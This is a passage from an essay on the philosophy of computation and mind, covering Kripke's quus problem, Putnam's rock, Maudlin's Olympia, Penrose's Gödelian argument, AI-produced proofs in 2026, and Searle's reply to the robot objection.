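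This example resembles Searle's room and invites the same reply, that the whole system may understand even if the tiny person doesn't. Block was more cautious about such stories than Searle was. He reported an objection by the philosopher William Lycan, a version of the enlarged-brain reply to Leibniz in which the visitor shrinks to the size of a molecule. Block agreed that this changes one's intuitions, and said that his own example would need much more work to become a serious argument. He thought his verdict was justified because the causal relations among the robot's states don't mirror those among our mental states.

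That reason may hold for a computer that reasons about a description of you. It is doubtful for the machine that simulates your neurons, where the stored numbers affect one another in the same pattern as your cells do when they fire. Block called this part of his case "incomplete" and said only that the simulating machines are "arguably" unintelligent. He had called the tree's lack of intelligence conclusive.

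## Whether a machine follows its rules at all, 1982 to 1996

Arguments about Searle's room assume that the operator and a computer follow rules in the same sense. The operator reads an instruction in English, understands it and carries it out. A computer's processor, the part that carries out instructions, does not read them. When the hamburger program gets to "if it was burned", a pattern of voltages connects the stored fact to a circuit, and the circuit's output determines which pattern comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly says only that a computer follows its program "in some sense".

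### Obeying a rule and conforming to one

People obey a rule when it is their reason for acting, but anything whose behaviour fits the rule conforms to it. A visitor to Britain who keeps left because the law requires it is obeying the law, while an empty car that rolls down the left side of the road only conforms to it. Turing similarly distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature that a body can't obey or disobey. By this test, the operator obeys his rule book, but the processor only conforms to its program.

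The difference between following rules and conforming to them doesn't defeat Searle's argument. The operator carries out every step a processor would and also understands English, yet he still knows no Chinese. But the difference weakens the everyday objection, which often relies on the picture of a clerk mindlessly obeying orders, because a computer contains no such clerk. If "it only follows rules" means that a computer only conforms to them, the same is true of a nerve cell, and the sceptic needs another reason to think that brains understand and computers don't.

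In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that acting intelligently doesn't mean first consulting a rule and then applying it, as if a chef had to recite recipes to himself before he could cook. Consulting rules is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player may recall a sound maxim about pawns when she should be worrying about her king. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule, she would need another rule for choosing the maxim, and another for choosing that rule, and she would never make a move.

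People must therefore do some things intelligently without consulting a rule. When the operator reads "go back to page 12", he doesn't need a second book to tell him how to read the first. Ryle's regress is a good argument against an inner rule book that someone has to read, but it doesn't apply to a brain or a computer that conforms to a program nobody reads.

In a 2002 essay, John Haugeland argued that even a processor has to understand something, because we can make sense of a machine as executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the instructions as meaningful. On this view, the pattern for "add" means add because the processor adds when it receives that pattern. Contrary to Searle, this would give a computer some semantics, but only for instructions such as "add" and "go to". It would not cover the stored fact that a hamburger was burned, which the processor treats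 like any other yes or no. Haugeland's argument also depends on there being a fact about whether the processor is adding, which Saul Kripke had questioned twenty years earlier.

### Plus and quus

Kripke took his problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. When the pupil gets to 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His teacher can point to the earlier examples, but they fit "add 2 up to 1000 and then add 4" as well as they fit "add 2". Wittgenstein's paradox was that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because anything a person does will fit the rule under some interpretation. His own answer was that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that their grasp shows in how they act, within a practice where they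 count some actions as obeying the rule and others as going against it.

Kripke's version, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), uses addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that what you have always meant by "plus" is another function, which Kripke called quus:

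```
if x is below 57 and y is below 57:
    answer x + y
otherwise:
    answer 5
```

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

If the sceptic is right, you should have said 5. The two functions agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so even if you had worked out every one of those sums, your answers would still fit both. Most people have added larger numbers, but everyone has done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can always replace 57 with a large enough number. In a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke says he had given himself only "a finite number of examples" of the function he meant.

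The sceptic asks for a fact about you that makes it true that you meant plus, and that shows why you ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. He accepts that 125 is the correct sum, and he doesn't doubt your memory. Any kind of fact will do, even one about your private thoughts. You might say that you add by counting, as when you count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless the heap was made by joining two others, one of them with at least 57 marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Each rule you cite to explain the last one needs explaining too, which is a regress much like Ryle's.

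A more promising reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed to say 125 if anyone asked, as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so your dispositions also fit a function that gives the sum for numbers you could manage and 5 for the rest. One could say that you would give the right sum with a bigger brain and a longer life, but nobody knows what such a brain would do, and Kripke thought it might go mad. One could add that it would carry out your present intentions, but what you intend by "plus" is the point at issue.

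He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. If what you mean is whatever you are disposed to say, then someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. But what a person means determines what they should say, which may differ from what they are disposed to say. Kripke regarded this as the basic objection, and it is harder to answer than the one about long numbers, because a rule that nobody could break would not be a rule.

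### Opening up the machine

Kripke argued that we can't escape the problem by opening up a computer and looking for the extra test. If "the machine" means a program on paper, the sceptic can ask how to interpret its instructions, just as he asked about "plus". If it means a physical object, there are two other problems. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains them using the transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in 1984.

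Physical machines are finite. A device with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them one digit at a time from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry a 1. No such device can multiply numbers of every length, because the amount it has to store grows with their length. Burgess invents "nultiplication", which is the same as multiplication for numbers below N and gives 0 otherwise, where N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. No machine's output will ever show which of the two it was computing.

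Physical machines also break down. Most people would say that a calculator showing 5 for 68 + 57 has a fault, but that is true only if it is supposed to compute plus. If it is supposed to compute quus, it is working properly, and a calculator that shows 125 has the fault. As Buechner (2012) puts it in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, we can tell that a machine has broken down only if we assume which function it computes. Burgess considers this Kripke's most important point. Whether a machine is malfunctioning, unlike how much it weighs, depends on which program we compare it with. Feser (2012) notes in *Kripke contra computationalism* that it is therefore circular to say that the calculator would have shown 125 if it hadn't malfunctioned.

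Several readers of Feser's post replied that a machine's wiring shows which rule it follows. A former programmer said that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could certainly work out whether it was an adding or a "quadding" machine. Another reader pointed out that all real computers quadd, because they run out of room. For example, a processor that stores whole numbers in 32 binary digits gets 0 when it adds 1 to 4,294,967,295. An engineer can see this in the circuits without asking what anyone intended.

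These readers are right about what the machine will do. Its circuits determine what happens when two patterns of voltage arrive, even if those patterns have never arrived before. But the circuits don't determine what the voltages stand for. A circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means yes, but "or" if high means no. The circuits also don't determine whether the 0 is a mistake. This matters little for whether the machine executes a program, if executing means going through certain changes of state, but much more for whether it has beliefs, because anything with beliefs can be wrong, so something must make some of its states errors.

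For a pocket calculator, the designer's intentions seem to provide this standard, since the manufacturer meant it to add and 5 is therefore wrong. But the standard then comes from the minds of the people who built the calculator. As Kripke observed, no person designed the human brain, and the philosophers he was criticising didn't want to say that a god had. Burgess adds that even if a god had, we would have to know what the god intended. Natural selection might take the designer's place, since it explains why hearts pump blood and perhaps why people add. According to Feser's summary, Buechner replies that for any program selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value. That is true of multiplication and nultiplication, which differ only for numbers no animal has met. But it is less clear that selection provides no basis at all for calling something a malfunction,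 and philosophers who explain meaning by causal history hold that it does provide one.

Burgess raises another reply, from the followers of David Lewis. Some distinctions may be more natural than others, whatever people think of them. When a diamond cutter taps a small part of a crystal's surface, the whole crystal splits along one of its natural planes. Similarly, a few sums might be enough to pick out addition, because quaddition is less natural. Burgess finds this hard to believe, but if the reply works, it would work for a calculator as well as for a person.

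Later writers disagree about how far Kripke's argument undermines the idea of a computer. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that a very minor addition to the standard account of computing avoids the circularity. Buechner disagreed in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), and extended the argument from minds to ordinary computers. He thinks it leaves us no evidence that could show which function a machine computes, and that we may never know what computers are unless someone solves the problem. That conclusion seems too strong, because engineers can predict and repair computers without solving it.

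The argument about faults has also continued. Tucker (2018), in *Miscomputation*, holds that any good theory of computation has to explain how a machine can compute wrongly, as distinct from failing because of something like a flat battery. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, replies that supposed miscomputations are all either hardware problems or programming errors. His view removes one puzzling kind of error, but whether a stuck gear is a hardware problem still depends on what somebody wants the machine to do.

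Researchers can test a version of this question on language models. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher reported that models trained on sums up to a certain length were almost always right within that length, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer sums. They also examined six remedies from earlier research, many of which delayed the collapse to longer sums but didn't prevent it. This is evidence that these models had not learned a general rule for addition. Kripke's problem is different, because these models' outputs differ from correct addition in cases that were tested, whereas a model that added correctly at every length anyone tried would still fit some version of quus.

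Kripke's Wittgenstein gave up looking for a fact inside the speaker that settles what they mean. On his solution, we can say that someone means plus if their answers agree with ours often enough, and the community corrects them when they don't. Barman and colleagues think this solution helps people more than models, since people belong to a continuing practice of correction, while a model in a test faces only a fixed list of answers. But that limit comes from the test, and nothing in Kripke's solution prevents people from correcting a machine in daily use, as they correct a child.

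The quus problem can't show that people understand and machines don't. If it shows that no fact makes a calculator add, it shows the same about a person, unless people have something machines lack that settles which rule they follow. Kripke rejected conscious experience as a candidate, and he found the idea of a basic mental state of meaning addition by "plus" mysterious.

### A rock that runs a program

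Kripke asked which program a machine is running. Hilary Putnam went further and argued, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), that any ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. In the 1960s Putnam had been the first to propose that mental states are like the states of a running program, and his proof was partly an argument against that view. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the proof step by step.

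A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example has two states and no input:

```
if in state A: go to state B
if in state B: go to state A
```

Now take a rock and watch it from 12:00 to 12:07. Its surroundings are always changing, and radiation and gravity from them alter it slightly, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can then give a name to the range of states it passes through in each minute, and assign a state of the automaton to each name:

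| Minute beginning | State of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | B |
| 12:04 | s5 | A |
| 12:05 | s6 | B |
| 12:06 | s7 | A |

If "a" means being in state s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "b" means being in state s2, s4 or s6, then the rock goes from a to b and back again, exactly as the automaton's rules require. The same method works for any automaton without input, however many states it has, so a rock would have a mind if going through the right states were enough for one.

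Putnam accepted that a rock can't imitate a machine that takes questions and gives answers. He claimed only that any object with such a machine's inputs and outputs runs every program with those inputs and outputs. That would still remove the difference between Block's tree-searcher and a program that works out its replies, and having a mind would again depend only on behaviour.

In 1990 Searle made a similar claim with less argument. He said that under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that a thing runs a program only for an observer who interprets it that way. If he was right, programs can't explain how brains understand. But the everyday objection that "it only runs if-statements" also fails, because it would be just as true of a wall or a brain.

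### The branches not taken

Chalmers answers that Putnam's rock matches only a record of one run of a program. For the angry man, the hamburger program runs three tests and prints "No, he did not." A rock could match those steps. But the program also specifies that if the man had paid, the answer would have been "I cannot tell," and nothing in the rock corresponds to this branch. An object executes a program only if it would have taken the other branches had the facts been different.

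Block gave the same answer to Searle in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. Part of a wall is a logic gate only if its states match the gate's inputs and output, and would still have matched had the inputs been different.

Putnam's rock is unreliable even on the branches it does take. It went from a to b in its actual surroundings, but a passing lorry might have sent it into some other state. A real computer's steps are reliable across a wide range of conditions.

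Chalmers then shows that a cleverer version of Putnam's trick gets around both problems. Suppose the object contains a clock, which goes through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Scratches on a rock could serve as the dial. Suppose too that the automaton has states C and D, which lead to each other and never come up in the actual run. With the dial at 1, we assign the clock's successive states to A, B, A, B as before. With the dial at 2, we assign them to C, D, C, D. Now, if the object had been in state C, it would have gone to state D. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that has no input.

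Chalmers takes this to show that automata without input are too simple to be models of a mind. Their states follow one fixed sequence, whatever happens in the world. A videotape of his life would also go through the right sequence, he says, but it couldn't have gone any other way. A person, by contrast, would have acted differently in other circumstances, even if fate had fixed everything they will ever do.

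Input alone doesn't quite solve the problem. One machine might output 0 for every number it receives, while another tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, the list gives it a different state for every history, and we can match those states to the steps of the second machine. Chalmers therefore also requires each component of a program's state to correspond to a separate region of the object. A state usually has many components, such as the four facts in the hamburger program. The regions must affect one another as the program prescribes, whatever combination of states they are in.

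An object could meet this requirement without really running the program only if every part kept a record of all the others. With three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. Chalmers admits that his definition wrongly counts such an object as running the program, and he leaves the repair to others. No such object could exist in our universe, so the definition works well enough for real machines. Under this definition, a laptop runs WordStar, and so would the room's slips of paper if the operator were following the WordStar program, but Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't.

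This is a good answer to Putnam and Searle, and it also applies to brains. Whether a brain runs a certain program is a matter of fact, though it will run many at once, as a computer does. The answer doesn't solve Kripke's problem. A calculator with a stuck gear satisfies Chalmers's definition for whatever odd program describes how it actually works, and the definition doesn't determine which program it ought to be running. Chalmers also says he has done only the easy half of the work, since he has yet to show that running the right program gives something a mind.

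### Olympia

If executing a program depends on branches that never run, how could those branches make a difference to a mind? Tim Maudlin built an argument on this question in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), seven years before Chalmers's paper. He asks how little a machine can do while still running a program that supposedly produces a conscious experience, such as a toothache.

He starts with a clockwork computer called Klara, which may be as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Suppose someone runs the toothache program on Klara once and records which troughs it visits and what it does to each. They can then lay out troughs in the order of the visits, with pipes joining those that stand for the same original trough. A simple arm that moves from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others, can repeat everything Klara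 did to the tape. The arm alone isn't computing anything of interest, since it would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs.

Maudlin then adds the missing branches. At each trough he puts a float, and a chain from the float to a wooden block that jams the gears of a spare copy of Klara, stopped at that point in the program. If the water level is not what it was in the recorded run, the float moves and pulls out the block. The copy takes over and the arm stops. He calls the whole machine Olympia, and her program amounts to this:

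```
for each trough, from left to right:
    if the water level differs from the recorded run:
        stop the arm and start this trough's copy of Klara
    otherwise:
        fill it, empty it or leave it, as in the recorded run
```

Olympia would respond correctly to any tape, so it is running the toothache program. But when it gets the original tape, only the arm moves, while the floats and copies stay still and the chains hang slack.

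Maudlin uses her to show that three plausible principles can't all be true:

- Anything that runs the right program on the right tape has the experience.
- Nothing has an experience because of its program unless it is running a program that isn't trivial.
- What something experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

The first principle implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm without the copies has none. But the arm moves in the same way in both cases and nothing else happens, so the third principle implies that there can't be a toothache in one case and not the other. Maudlin keeps the third principle and concludes that running a program is never enough for consciousness.

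Maudlin argues that the idle copies play no part in what is going on, though a defender of programs might say they do. He compares them to pins on a pinball table that the ball never goes near. If someone removes a few of those pins, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although it would now behave differently if launched in another direction. He also imagines a thin piece of metal hanging between the gears of each copy, touching nothing. The metal would jam the gears if the copy ever started, so with it in place Olympia no longer runs the program. It is hard to believe that this would stop her toothache.

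Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computations that carry it out, so a computational theory of consciousness is still possible. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, agrees with Maudlin that untaken branches make no difference to experience. He accepts that a rock doesn't run a whole program, but argues that over a limited time it does go through the sequence of states in a single run. If untaken branches don't matter, that sequence should be enough for experience, and the problem of Putnam's conscious rocks returns. Chalmers calls Maudlin's questions very interesting but says they need a separate treatment.

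The argument is strongest for consciousness, because an experience such as a toothache happens at a particular time. Understanding is partly an ability, and abilities often depend on inactive parts. Two smoke alarms may both be silent, but if one has a broken wire, only the other can detect a fire. Similarly, whether something understands a story may depend on how it would have answered questions that nobody asked. In that sense Olympia can understand more without the pieces of metal than with them, even if her answers and movements are the same.

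Maudlin anticipated this reply. He objected that an ability has to show itself in particular acts, and that it would be absurd if Olympia meant what she wrote when the metal was out but meant nothing by the same words when it was in. That sounds absurd if meaning something is an event that accompanies the words, but less so if it includes being able to explain what one meant, because the metal would stop her from doing that.

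His conclusion also applies to brains. Suppose a perfect scanner records every nerve cell in someone's brain twice and finds exactly the same activity, although a connection that wasn't in use was cut between the recordings. Researchers would surely say that the person had the same experience both times. A theory that identifies experience with running a program may imply that the person was conscious only the first time. Maudlin allowed that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might feel a toothache, as long as the parts that give it its program also produce its activity. He did not conclude that brains have some special ingredient or that machines can't be conscious.

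## Penrose's argument that understanding is not an algorithm, 1989 to 2026

Searle and Block allowed that a program might behave exactly like a person, and denied only that this would give it a mind. Roger Penrose accepted Searle's Chinese room argument but went further. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that no algorithm of any size could match human understanding, because mathematicians can see truths that the algorithm could never establish. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to conscious computers, therefore places Penrose's objection among those about inputs and outputs.

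Penrose's argument is about mathematical insight, not about what words mean. A program might still understand a story about a hamburger even if Penrose's argument succeeds, and Searle's argument does not depend on Penrose's.

### Gödel, Turing and Lucas

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers simple arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He constructed a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved it, the formula would be false, and the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove the formula, which makes the formula true. Gödel also showed that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

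Turing found a similar limit for programs. Some programs stop, and others run for ever, like this one:

```
start with n = 1
repeat:
    if n is odd and is the sum of two even numbers:
        stop
    otherwise:
        add 1 to n
```

A program that searches for two even numbers with an odd sum, and stops only if it finds them, will never stop. Running it for a year would not prove this, but anyone who remembers that two even numbers add up to an even number can see it. Turing proved that no single program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether that program will stop.

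The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Any machine is a formal system in physical form, he wrote, so there is a formula that we can see is true but the machine can't produce as true. Engineers could add the formula to the machine, but the improved machine would have a Gödel formula of its own. Turing had anticipated this kind of argument in 1950, objecting that it would be a petty triumph over one machine and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answered that his opponent has to name a particular machine as equal to a mind, and that he need only beat that one.

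This answers Turing well, but Lucas has a more serious problem. Gödel's proof shows only that the formula is true if the machine is consistent. Lucas admitted that he had to be able to say the machine was consistent, and that there is "no absolute proof of this".

### Penrose's argument line by line

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem from a lecture course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) recalled that his view had been close to strong AI until then. His main argument uses Turing's theorem. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospective on his original paper, Lucas (2003) agreed that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines.

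Give every program a number, and let A be a procedure that examines other programs. When A establishes that a program runs for ever, it signals this by stopping. The argument then has five lines:

1. Suppose A captures every sound way mathematicians have of telling that a computation never stops. If A stops when given the numbers q and n, then program q really does run for ever on input n.
2. Now use A only on programs that receive their own number as input. This needs just one number, n, so it is itself a program with a number. Call that number k.
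3. Give program k its own number. It now uses A to examine whether program k, given k, runs for ever.
4. If A stopped, then by line 1 program k, given k, would run for ever. But that computation is the very one A is carrying out, so it would have stopped. A therefore never stops.
5. So program k, given k, runs for ever. We have just seen this, but A can't establish it.

Written as conditional rules, program k is very short:

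```
program k, given n:
    use A to examine whether program n, given n, runs for ever
    if A establishes that it does:
        stop
```

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not establish what is true by using "a knowably sound algorithm", meaning one that never gives a wrong verdict and that we could know never does. Few critics dispute this conclusion. McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, called the reasoning convincing, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought the conclusion seemed correct. But they disagree with Penrose about how much the conclusion rules out.

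Line 5 depends on our knowing that A is sound. Without that knowledge, we can conclude only that program k runs for ever *if* A is sound. Chalmers points out that a formal system can prove the same kind of conditional about itself. So people may still be running an algorithm that sometimes gives wrong answers, or a sound one that they can't tell is sound.

### Programs that make mistakes

McDermott thinks mathematicians obviously don't embody a sound algorithm, because they make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody pointed out the error until 1890. McDermott also accuses Penrose of confusing the rules by which a computer changes its state with rules for drawing true conclusions. A computer can follow its program perfectly and still print "P and not-P". If someone showed McDermott a program and claimed that it embodied him, he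 would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he was concerned with what they can see in principle. He thought that giving up this ideal would endanger mathematics and most of science. But programs can correct their errors too. Hilary Putnam pointed out that a program simulating mathematicians who change their minds would have to be able to revise its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs.

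A program could start by guessing that all other programs run for ever, then run them all a little at a time and withdraw its guess about any that stops. It would eventually be right about every one, including program k, but nobody could tell which of its guesses were final. Penrose asked how mathematicians could get closer to an ideal beyond computation if they were only computers. This program gets closer to such an ideal by making mistakes and correcting them.

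### Programs too long to check

A sound program might also be too complicated for anyone to see that it is sound. Putnam imagined one as long as the New York telephone book. Even if each method that mathematicians knowingly use were obviously valid, and the program generated exactly those methods, people might be unable to tell that it did so by reading it. Putnam thought Penrose had considered programs simple enough to grasp and programs too long to write down, but had overlooked those in between.

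Penrose argued that if our reasoning followed a set of axioms and rules, we would see that each of them was valid, since we would be unlikely to rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a brain wouldn't look like a tidy logical system. It would take in a statement, run a computation and print "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert it into axioms and rules, but a single rule might be about as complicated as the whole simulation.

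In reply, Penrose asked where such an algorithm could have come from. Our ancestors had no use for advanced set theory, so he thought it very unlikely that natural selection had given them an algorithm capable of it. He thought selection had favoured a general ability to understand. That is plausible, but his argument also requires that no algorithm could provide that ability. He also argued that if engineers built a robot mathematician by training it, they would at least know the training procedure and could use it to work out the formal system the robot embodied.

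A person can know how a system was made without knowing that it is sound. Anyone can read the 200 lines of code that train Karpathy's small language model, and could in principle calculate every resulting weight, but this wouldn't show that everything a much larger model writes about mathematics is true.

Maudlin objected instead that a person's total output is finite, so some program could produce it all. Penrose answered that whoever stored the right answers to hard mathematical questions would first need to understand mathematics. As with Block's tree, that is a good reason not to credit the stored list with insight, but it doesn't rule out that the person who wrote the list was running an algorithm.

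### Can mathematicians know they are sound?

Penrose considered another argument the central new one in *Shadows of the Mind*, and he complained that Chalmers was the only critic who had discussed it in detail. Suppose that a system, F, captures every method of proof open to people. A mathematician reasons that if she is F, then F is sound, because she trusts her own methods. F would also be sound with the statement "I am F" added, so the Gödel sentence of this larger system must be true. The larger system can't prove that sentence, yet she has reached it using only her own methods and the supposition that she is F. Penrose concluded that she can't be F. The argument doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and see that it is sound.

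Chalmers took Penrose's second argument much more seriously than the first. After discussions with Daryl McCullough, he concluded that its flaw was the assumption that we know we are sound. Suppose a mathematician is certain that none of her beliefs is false, and let S be the statement "I do not believe S". If she believed S, it would be false, so she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that is S, so she now believes S, which makes it false. Her certainty leads to a contradiction even though nothing here assumes that she is a computer.

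Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the mathematician's certainty covers only statements that some computation never stops, because the contradiction depends on S, which isn't such a statement. He described an imaginary reasoner that gives only true verdicts on these statements and can consistently trust itself. The example shows that this kind of self-trust is possible, but the reasoner in it is not an algorithm. Penrose would still have to show that real mathematicians have such certainty about all their methods, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

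McCullough also offered the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." Other people can see that it is true, but Penrose can't be unassailably certain of it without making it false. Penrose called such sentences a travesty of his argument, which concerns the methods mathematicians share. They don't address that argument, but they show that someone can be unable to see a truth about himself that everyone else can see, whether or not he is a machine.

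Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his own theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number equations. He believed the mind surpasses machines but admitted he had no convincing argument for it. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that there is a consensus that his either-or conclusion holds, but no compelling evidence for or against either half.

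The argument still has defenders. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) restates it sympathetically and notes that Penrose gave the opening public address at the Gödel centenary conference in Vienna in 2006. The logician Solomon Feferman shared Penrose's conclusion, calling a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that the argument did nothing to strengthen that view. He also corrected several technical errors, though he thought they didn't undermine Penrose's case by themselves. *Martin Davis* (2025) quotes the logician Martin Davis, who thought people were machines, as saying that Gödel's theorem has "nothing decisive to contribute" to whether mathematicians develop theories by algorithm.

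*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and denies that machines are unable to verify their own consistency. It argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that matters, although it still can't prove the formula Gödel used. This may answer Lucas, but Penrose's five-line argument needs only one truth that A does not establish, and program k still provides one.

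### What AI systems proved in 2026

Feferman had a different reason for thinking that machines couldn't share the understanding that proofs take. He wrote that mathematicians arrive at proofs through a mixture of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, "for which there are no general rules". Unlike Penrose's theorem, this claim can be tested against evidence, and a great deal of evidence appeared in 2026.

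In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and noted that it used ideas from a distant field. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The paper came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

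On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that a single model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and used an average of about three hours of computing for each solution it found. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which implies that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. The proof also settled, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the next day. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's model Claude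 to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* puts the proof's Lean code at about 17.4 million lines.

Experts had spent years on these problems. In August, the theorist Henry Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had mixed feelings about a batch of results that included one on a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

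A computer can in principle find any proof by trying every string of symbols, but in practice this would take too long. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that for proofs of 1,000 symbols the universe would decay long before a computer had checked all 2^1000 strings. In 1956 Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that a machine with a much faster method could replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The 2026 models plainly do better than blind search, though they have no method guaranteed to work on every problem.

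A trained model runs a fixed algorithm, and it found proofs that people had missed for decades. This is strong evidence against Feferman's claim about machines. Feferman may still be right that there are no general rules for finding proofs, if he means rules of conduct in Turing's sense, which a mathematician could consciously follow. Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity in 1939, and *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) concludes only that part of intuition can be learned.

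Penrose could object that mathematicians care about the ideas behind a proof, while Lean checks only the symbols. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that people can barely understand many of the new papers. It also describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for the fluid equations differs from the one in the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. So a correct proof isn't enough to show that a model grasped an idea. How the model approached the problem is better evidence, as when it applied mathematics from a distant field to Erdős's question.

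None of these proofs refutes Penrose's five lines. Lean's logic is a formal system, so it can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, however many theorems people and models prove in it. A finite number of successes also can't show that a program could establish everything people could. Lucas said in 1961 that machines might one day do nearly everything better than people and still fail to prove their own Gödel formula.

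But the five lines don't count against the models either, because nobody thinks the models are sound. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs. A language model also isn't restricted to what Lean can prove. It can go through Gödel's reasoning in English and conclude that Lean's logic is consistent because its axioms seem true. Mathematicians believe it is consistent for the same reason.

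Penrose made one prediction that can be checked without assessing his logical argument. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue with a robot mathematician, and in 1996 he wrote that he certainly didn't believe a computer-controlled robot could manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". Language models now produce such dialogue every day.

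## Whether links to the world give the symbols meaning, 1990 to 2026

A machine can converse about hamburgers without ever encountering one. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, made or eaten one. The operator in Searle's room knows too, but nothing connects the Chinese symbols he handles with hamburgers. Some of Searle's critics at Yale therefore proposed a robot. Its computer would receive pictures from a television camera and control arms and legs, so that it could walk around, hammer nails and eat. They said this machine, unlike Schank's, would really understand.

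Searle answered that this "robot reply" gives up the claim he was attacking, because it says that understanding takes a program together with causal links to the outside world. He also thought the links would add no understanding. He imagined himself inside the robot, following the rules. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera's signals reach him as binary digits on a ticker tape. They are just more symbols to match by shape, and he still can't tell which Chinese word means hamburger.

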